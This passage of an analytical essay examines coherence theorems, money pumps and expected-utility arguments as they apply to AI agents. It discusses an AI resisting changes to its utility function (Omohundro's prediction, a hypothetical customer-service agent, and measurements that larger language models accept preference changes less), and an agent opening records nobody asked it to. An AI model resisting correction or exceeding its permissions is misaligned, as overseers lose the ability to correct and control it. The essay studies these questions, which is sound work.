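| von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility | nothing about losses |
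| Dutch book arguments | an agent with inconsistent probabilities, or a faulty way of updating them, will accept bets that guarantee a loss | constrains beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | nothing about preferences or losses |
| complete class theorem | an undominated policy maximises expected utility for some belief | assumes complete and transitive preferences |

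Several commenters objected to the title, since these are plainly theorems about some kind of coherence. One added that proponents never meant that every advanced AI would be an exact maximiser, since a very powerful system could violate an axiom only in some trivial case that never comes up. EJT replied that he was denying a weaker claim, that every agent who fails to maximise expected utility would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. He seems to be right about this, because the support for that claim comes from money-pump arguments, which need substantive assumptions that a theorem doesn't.

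His main counterexample violates completeness. Suppose an agent can't rank a Fabergé egg against its long-lost wedding album, even if the egg comes with a dollar more or less. It might swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. It can avoid this by never choosing an option it finds strictly worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it will therefore keep the album.

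If the agent looks ahead and its strict preferences are transitive, this policy never makes it act against a preference. Suppose it turns down X to reach a later choice. Because it looks ahead, it does so only if at least one of the later options, P, is no worse than X. Any forbidden option F is worse than X. If P were worse than F, then by transitivity P would also be worse than X, which is a contradiction. So the agent does not strictly prefer any forbidden option to P.

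Gustafsson would reply by appealing to Decision-Tree Separability. EJT answers that a prediction needs a different premise, that advanced AI systems will in fact ignore options they can no longer reach. An agent that avoids losses by remembering those options has a good reason not to ignore them. This answer is convincing about prediction. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think the answer also weakens Gustafsson's claim about rationality.

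Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that an agent with gaps in its preferences and a memory will eventually look from the outside like one with complete preferences, because each choice commits it to treating the options consistently from then on. EJT accepts that this can happen after a wide enough variety of choices, but notes that it may take a very long time. For example, after choosing the egg over the album, the agent must refuse to swap the egg for a slightly damaged album, but it may still have no preference between the egg and a slightly improved album. Bales, who defines preferences as dispositions to choose, suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model behaviour.

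Another commenter found a case in which following the policy is a mistake. An agent turns down X for a gamble that looks better, but it loses the gamble. It is then offered a slightly worse version of X, which is still much better than what it has. Under the original policy, the agent can't accept. EJT therefore restricted the policy to cases in which the agent has learned nothing relevant since turning down the earlier option.

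This restriction matters for the preservation axioms because the money pumps against them depend on the agent receiving news. The walker who prepares for the likeliest weather strictly prefers to have her umbrella before the forecast and strictly prefers to leave it behind afterwards. The objection based on completeness doesn't protect her, because its policy only applies when an agent can't compare the options, and she can compare them at both times.

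Bales rejects the exploitability premise mainly because nobody has a sure-loss argument for continuity. There is only a weaker argument, that an agent who violates continuity would pay a fixed price to remove an arbitrarily small risk, and he doubts that AGI would necessarily avoid such payments. An AI system that gave absolute priority to one rule, and considered everything else only to break ties, would violate continuity without being exploitable in the usual sense.

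### When any behaviour counts as coherent

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed the third premise. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises his point, an agent could have a utility function that rates its actual history above every other, which would make any behaviour coherent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention an "agent" that does nothing, which also maximises some utility function. So expected-utility maximisation alone doesn't imply that a system will seek power or resist being shut down.

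This is the same problem that arose when every belief made a new outcome, except that here every whole history does. It also affects the first premise. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) observes that someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't been money-pumped by the airline, because she may have wanted to visit Paris. EJT considers an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. The agent has a reason to change its behaviour if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting exactly what it wants if it cares about sequences of trades.

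Grace nevertheless defends a weaker conclusion, that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. In some situations, an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will choose worse by its own standards than some maximiser would, although she allows that these situations may never arise. The resulting pressure on the agent can be weak, and, as AI Impacts notes, it applies only to agents whose choices can frustrate their preferences.

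Whether the pressure produces a single-minded pursuit of goals depends on the preferences the agent starts with. If developers train a system to complete tasks, most of its preferences will probably concern the results of its actions, and making them consistent will leave it with consistent preferences about results. A creature that twitches for the sake of twitching would still do so after its preferences were made consistent. So the weaker argument is plausible, but its prediction depends mostly on what we assume the system already cares about, which is hard to know from its training. Levine points out that agents trained by reinforcement learning often don't adopt the reward as their own objective, especially once they operate outside the training environment.

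### The cost of being consistent

Computation is another obstacle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Camara, which shows that an agent can work out its best choices in a reasonable time for certain simple classes of utility function, but not for a large class of others. With one of these harder functions, the agent must either maximise approximately and violate some of the axioms, or satisfy the axioms and do badly by its original utility function, perhaps without coming close to the best result. In the second case it would be coherent but not very competent, which counts against the idea that competence leads to coherence.

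A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* made a similar point about everyday decisions, for which shortcuts often take less effort than computing expected utilities. But avoiding exploitation without expected utility also takes resources. EJT's policy requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, and another commenter asked whether the agent could make better use of that memory. The pressure towards coherence therefore depends on how the losses from an inconsistency compare with the effort of removing it.

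Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that complete preferences are a good design. If an AI assistant's rewards depend on the user's instructions, and it cares about the sum of its rewards over time, it has an incentive to persuade the user to give it easier instructions. They propose that the assistant should instead compare two courses of action only if both involve the same instructions at the same times, and have no preference between different series of instructions.

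A conditional preference relation has much the same structure, with beliefs in place of instructions. An agent with only this relation would have no reason to seek out pleasant beliefs. But deciding whether to read a report means choosing between the beliefs that might follow, and conditional preferences alone give the agent no basis for that choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to engineer such preferences at scale.

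### An AI agent that dislikes being unsure

We can now apply the argument to intrinsic belief dependence. Suppose an AI agent answers messages from a company's customers. It can reply to a message itself or pass it to an employee, who would reply equally well but whose time counts as a loss of 0.5. Let p be the agent's probability that the message comes from a business rather than a private customer. The right reply is the same in both cases, but the agent dislikes replying without knowing which kind of customer it is writing to, which counts as a loss of 4p(1 − p). These numbers match the two clinics example, so the agent passes the message on whenever p is between about 0.146 and 0.854.

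Suppose the developers use reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends only on the quality of the reply and the employee's time. Each unnecessary handover lowers the reward by 0.5. If p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the training messages, the agent hands over 71 per cent of them and loses about 0.35 per message, so training should put strong pressure on this unease. If only 2 per cent of messages leave the agent in that range, it loses 0.01 per message, and the pressure is much weaker. If the unease never subtracts more than 0.4, it never changes a choice, so a reward based on results can't penalise it.

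The pressure here comes from ordinary bad results and doesn't require a trader to exploit the agent. It can also favor preferences about beliefs. Levine describes an "active predictor", based on the theory of active inference, which values the information it expects to gain as well as the observations it wants. Valuing information directly is a substitute for planning how to use it and takes less computation, so a designer with limited computing power might deliberately give an agent preferences about its own beliefs.

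Omohundro predicted that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Whether the customer-service agent would keep its unease depends on exactly what it dislikes. Suppose p is 0.5. The agent would then normally pass the message on, with a loss of 0.5.

- If the agent dislikes the unpleasant state that uncertainty puts it in, removing the unease would let it reply at no cost. It would gain 0.5.
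- If the agent thinks it is bad to reply while unsure, however that feels, the modified agent would go ahead and reply. By its present standards this would cost 1 instead of 0.5, so it would resist the change.

The agent makes the same choices about messages in both cases, and neither version is incoherent once its beliefs count as part of the outcome. We therefore can't use the usual coherence argument to predict whether the agent would remove the trait. The walker who prepares for the likeliest weather can't be defended this way. An AI agent with her preferences would have a reason to change them if it expected to meet a trader like hers.

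An observer who tests the customer-service agent on easy messages, with p at 0.05 and 0.95, will see it reply itself both times. Any fixed table of utilities that fits those choices implies that the agent will also reply at p = 0.5, but there it passes the message on. The observer would also expect the agent to place no value on learning who the customer is, since it would reply either way. But at p = 0.5 it would give up as much as 0.5 in utility to find out, perhaps by looking through records that nobody asked it to open.

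The observer could also misread the agent's beliefs. Levine illustrates a way to infer them with an agent that chooses between two treatments and is scored on whether the patient is cured. A hidden variable determines which treatment works. The experimenter sets this variable to 1 with probability α and finds the value of α at which the agent switches treatments, which reveals how effective it thinks each one is. Richens and Everitt use this method to prove that an approximate causal model can be recovered from the choices of an agent that performs well across many such interventions.

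Suppose the agent thinks the first treatment always works if the variable is 1, and the second always works if it is 0. If the agent cares only about cures, it switches at α = 0.5. If it also dislikes giving the second treatment while unsure, which lowers that treatment's utility by 2α(1 − α), it switches at α = 0.293, like the patient with the specialist clinic. An experimenter who assumes that the agent cares only about cures would then conclude that it thinks the second treatment is only 41 per cent as effective as the first.

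This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to agents that do nearly as well as possible by the known score. This agent fails that condition at α = 0.4, where it picks the first treatment and cures 40 per cent of patients when it could have cured 60. But an experimenter has to check the condition before using the method. Levine notes that one can't infer both an agent's goals and its model of the world from its behaviour alone, because many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour.

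### Measurements on language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested how far the preferences of actual AI systems fit expected utility. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, then fitted a utility to each outcome with some random variation around it. If μ is the average utility of an outcome and σ² its variance, the probability that a model prefers x to y is

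Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| test | result for larger or more capable models | what it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| how consistently the model picks one of two outcomes | more consistently | completeness |
| how often three preferences form a cycle | less often, below 1 per cent for the largest | transitivity |
| value of a lottery against the average value of its prizes, with stated probabilities | smaller difference | independence and the pair axioms |
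| the same, with the model judging the probabilities itself | smaller difference | the same, plus the model's beliefs |
| how often a free-form answer is the option with the highest fitted utility | more often, over 60 per cent for the largest | whether the utilities guide choices |

For comparison, a model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. In the fourth test, the correlation between the difference and a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was about −0.68. This is substantial but leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

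The lottery tests are the most relevant to the pair axioms. If a model values every lottery at the probability-weighted average value of its prizes, the difference in value between two choices is linear in the probabilities, so continuity and both preservation axioms hold. These axioms can also hold for an agent that doesn't value lotteries this way, as they did for the patient whose preferences only weakened as bad news became more likely.

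These results are evidence of a trend towards expected utility, but they have several weaknesses as tests of the axioms. A forced choice hides gaps in preference. To distinguish a gap from indifference, a researcher would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model then prefers it, as in EJT's example with the egg and the extra dollar. That test would be difficult here, because a small improvement would barely affect the choices of a model whose answers vary a lot. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although its answer to a direct question may be that it has no such preference. It isn't obvious that a model forced to choose has a preference that strong.

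The models may also not believe the probabilities they read. In another experiment, Mazeika and colleagues asked models about situations that could lead to good or bad results with given probabilities. Larger models tended to value the situations according to the results they could lead to, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones. The models may have relied on their own expectations instead of the stated numbers. If so, a model could appear to violate a preservation axiom only because the researcher was wrong about what it believed.

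Not every kind of consistency improved with size. Larger models' choices between money now and money later fit a hyperbolic discount curve better and an exponential one worse. Hyperbolic discounting is a standard cause of inconsistency over time, because someone may prefer the larger, later of two payments when both are far away but switch to the smaller one when it is close. Larger models were also less willing to accept future changes to their preferences, especially major changes. This fits Omohundro's prediction that AI systems will protect their utility functions, although Mazeika and colleagues caution that it doesn't show models actively resisting such changes.

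None of these tests could easily detect intrinsic belief dependence. A model that reads one line about a 50 per cent chance of $100 and answers with a single letter doesn't have to act while unsure. A better test would give an agent a longer task with the same two options throughout, and vary the evidence so that its belief moved from near certainty to doubt and back. It would also check that the agent had no hidden way to prepare. The customer-service agent would fail such a test at p = 0.5 even if it valued every written lottery perfectly.

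### What it means to be close

Future measurements might show that an AI system nearly satisfies the axioms. Chambers and Echenique (2025) prove in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* that some such agents are also close to maximising expected utility.

In a version of Allais's example tested by Kahneman and Tversky, most respondents preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but most also preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. This pattern violates the independence axiom. Under a standard model of such choices, raising the 25 per cent chance to 27 per cent is enough to reverse the second preference, so the violation amounts to about two percentage points for these four lotteries.

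For the general result, give the best prize a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any other lottery is then the chance of the best prize, with the worst prize otherwise, that the agent finds equally good. Suppose two lotteries have utilities α₀ and α₁. Under expected utility, a mixture that gives the first a weight of λ has a utility of exactly

λα₀ + (1 − λ)α₁.

Chambers and Echenique allow this to be wrong by up to ε. If the agent's preferences are also complete, transitive and continuous, and meet two mild conditions on the best and worst prizes, then some expected-utility function lies within (k − 1)ε of the agent's own utility for any lottery with k possible prizes. If ε is 0.01, the error is less than 0.01 for a lottery with two prizes and less than 0.04 for one with five.

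Relaxing the independence axiom directly gives a much weaker guarantee. With n prizes, the bound is n²ε. For the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* and an ε of 0.01, the bound is 2,500 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it guarantees nothing. Both theorems also require a limit on every error, whereas Mazeika and colleagues report averages. A model with a small average error could still be far from expected utility for some lotteries.

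If a fixed table is within δ of the agent's real utility everywhere, an observer can use it to predict the agent's choice correctly whenever the two options differ by more than 2δ in the table. The size of these differences depends on the best and worst outcomes on the scale. If these are a flourishing civilisation and human extinction, the options in almost all everyday choices may differ by less than 0.01, and even a very good approximation would be little help in predicting them.

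A similar calculation limits what a trader can gain from an agent with a belief term. Let G(p) be the difference between the belief terms of choices a and b. Suppose the agent pays as much as it is willing to pay to swap b for a at belief r, and then, after any possible piece of news, as much as it is willing to pay to swap back. The part of its preference that comes from expected utility is linear, so it cancels out on average. The trader's average income is

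G(r) − (average of G after the news).

For the two clinics this is 1 − 0 = 1, the most the patient would pay in total for the two swaps. If G never exceeds 0.01 in either direction, the trader can't gain more than 0.02 per round on average, even if the time between the two trades is worth nothing to the agent. An agent that makes only a few such decisions would have little reason to change. An agent that handles millions of messages a day could lose much more in total, but only if the trader found new uncertainty to exploit each time.
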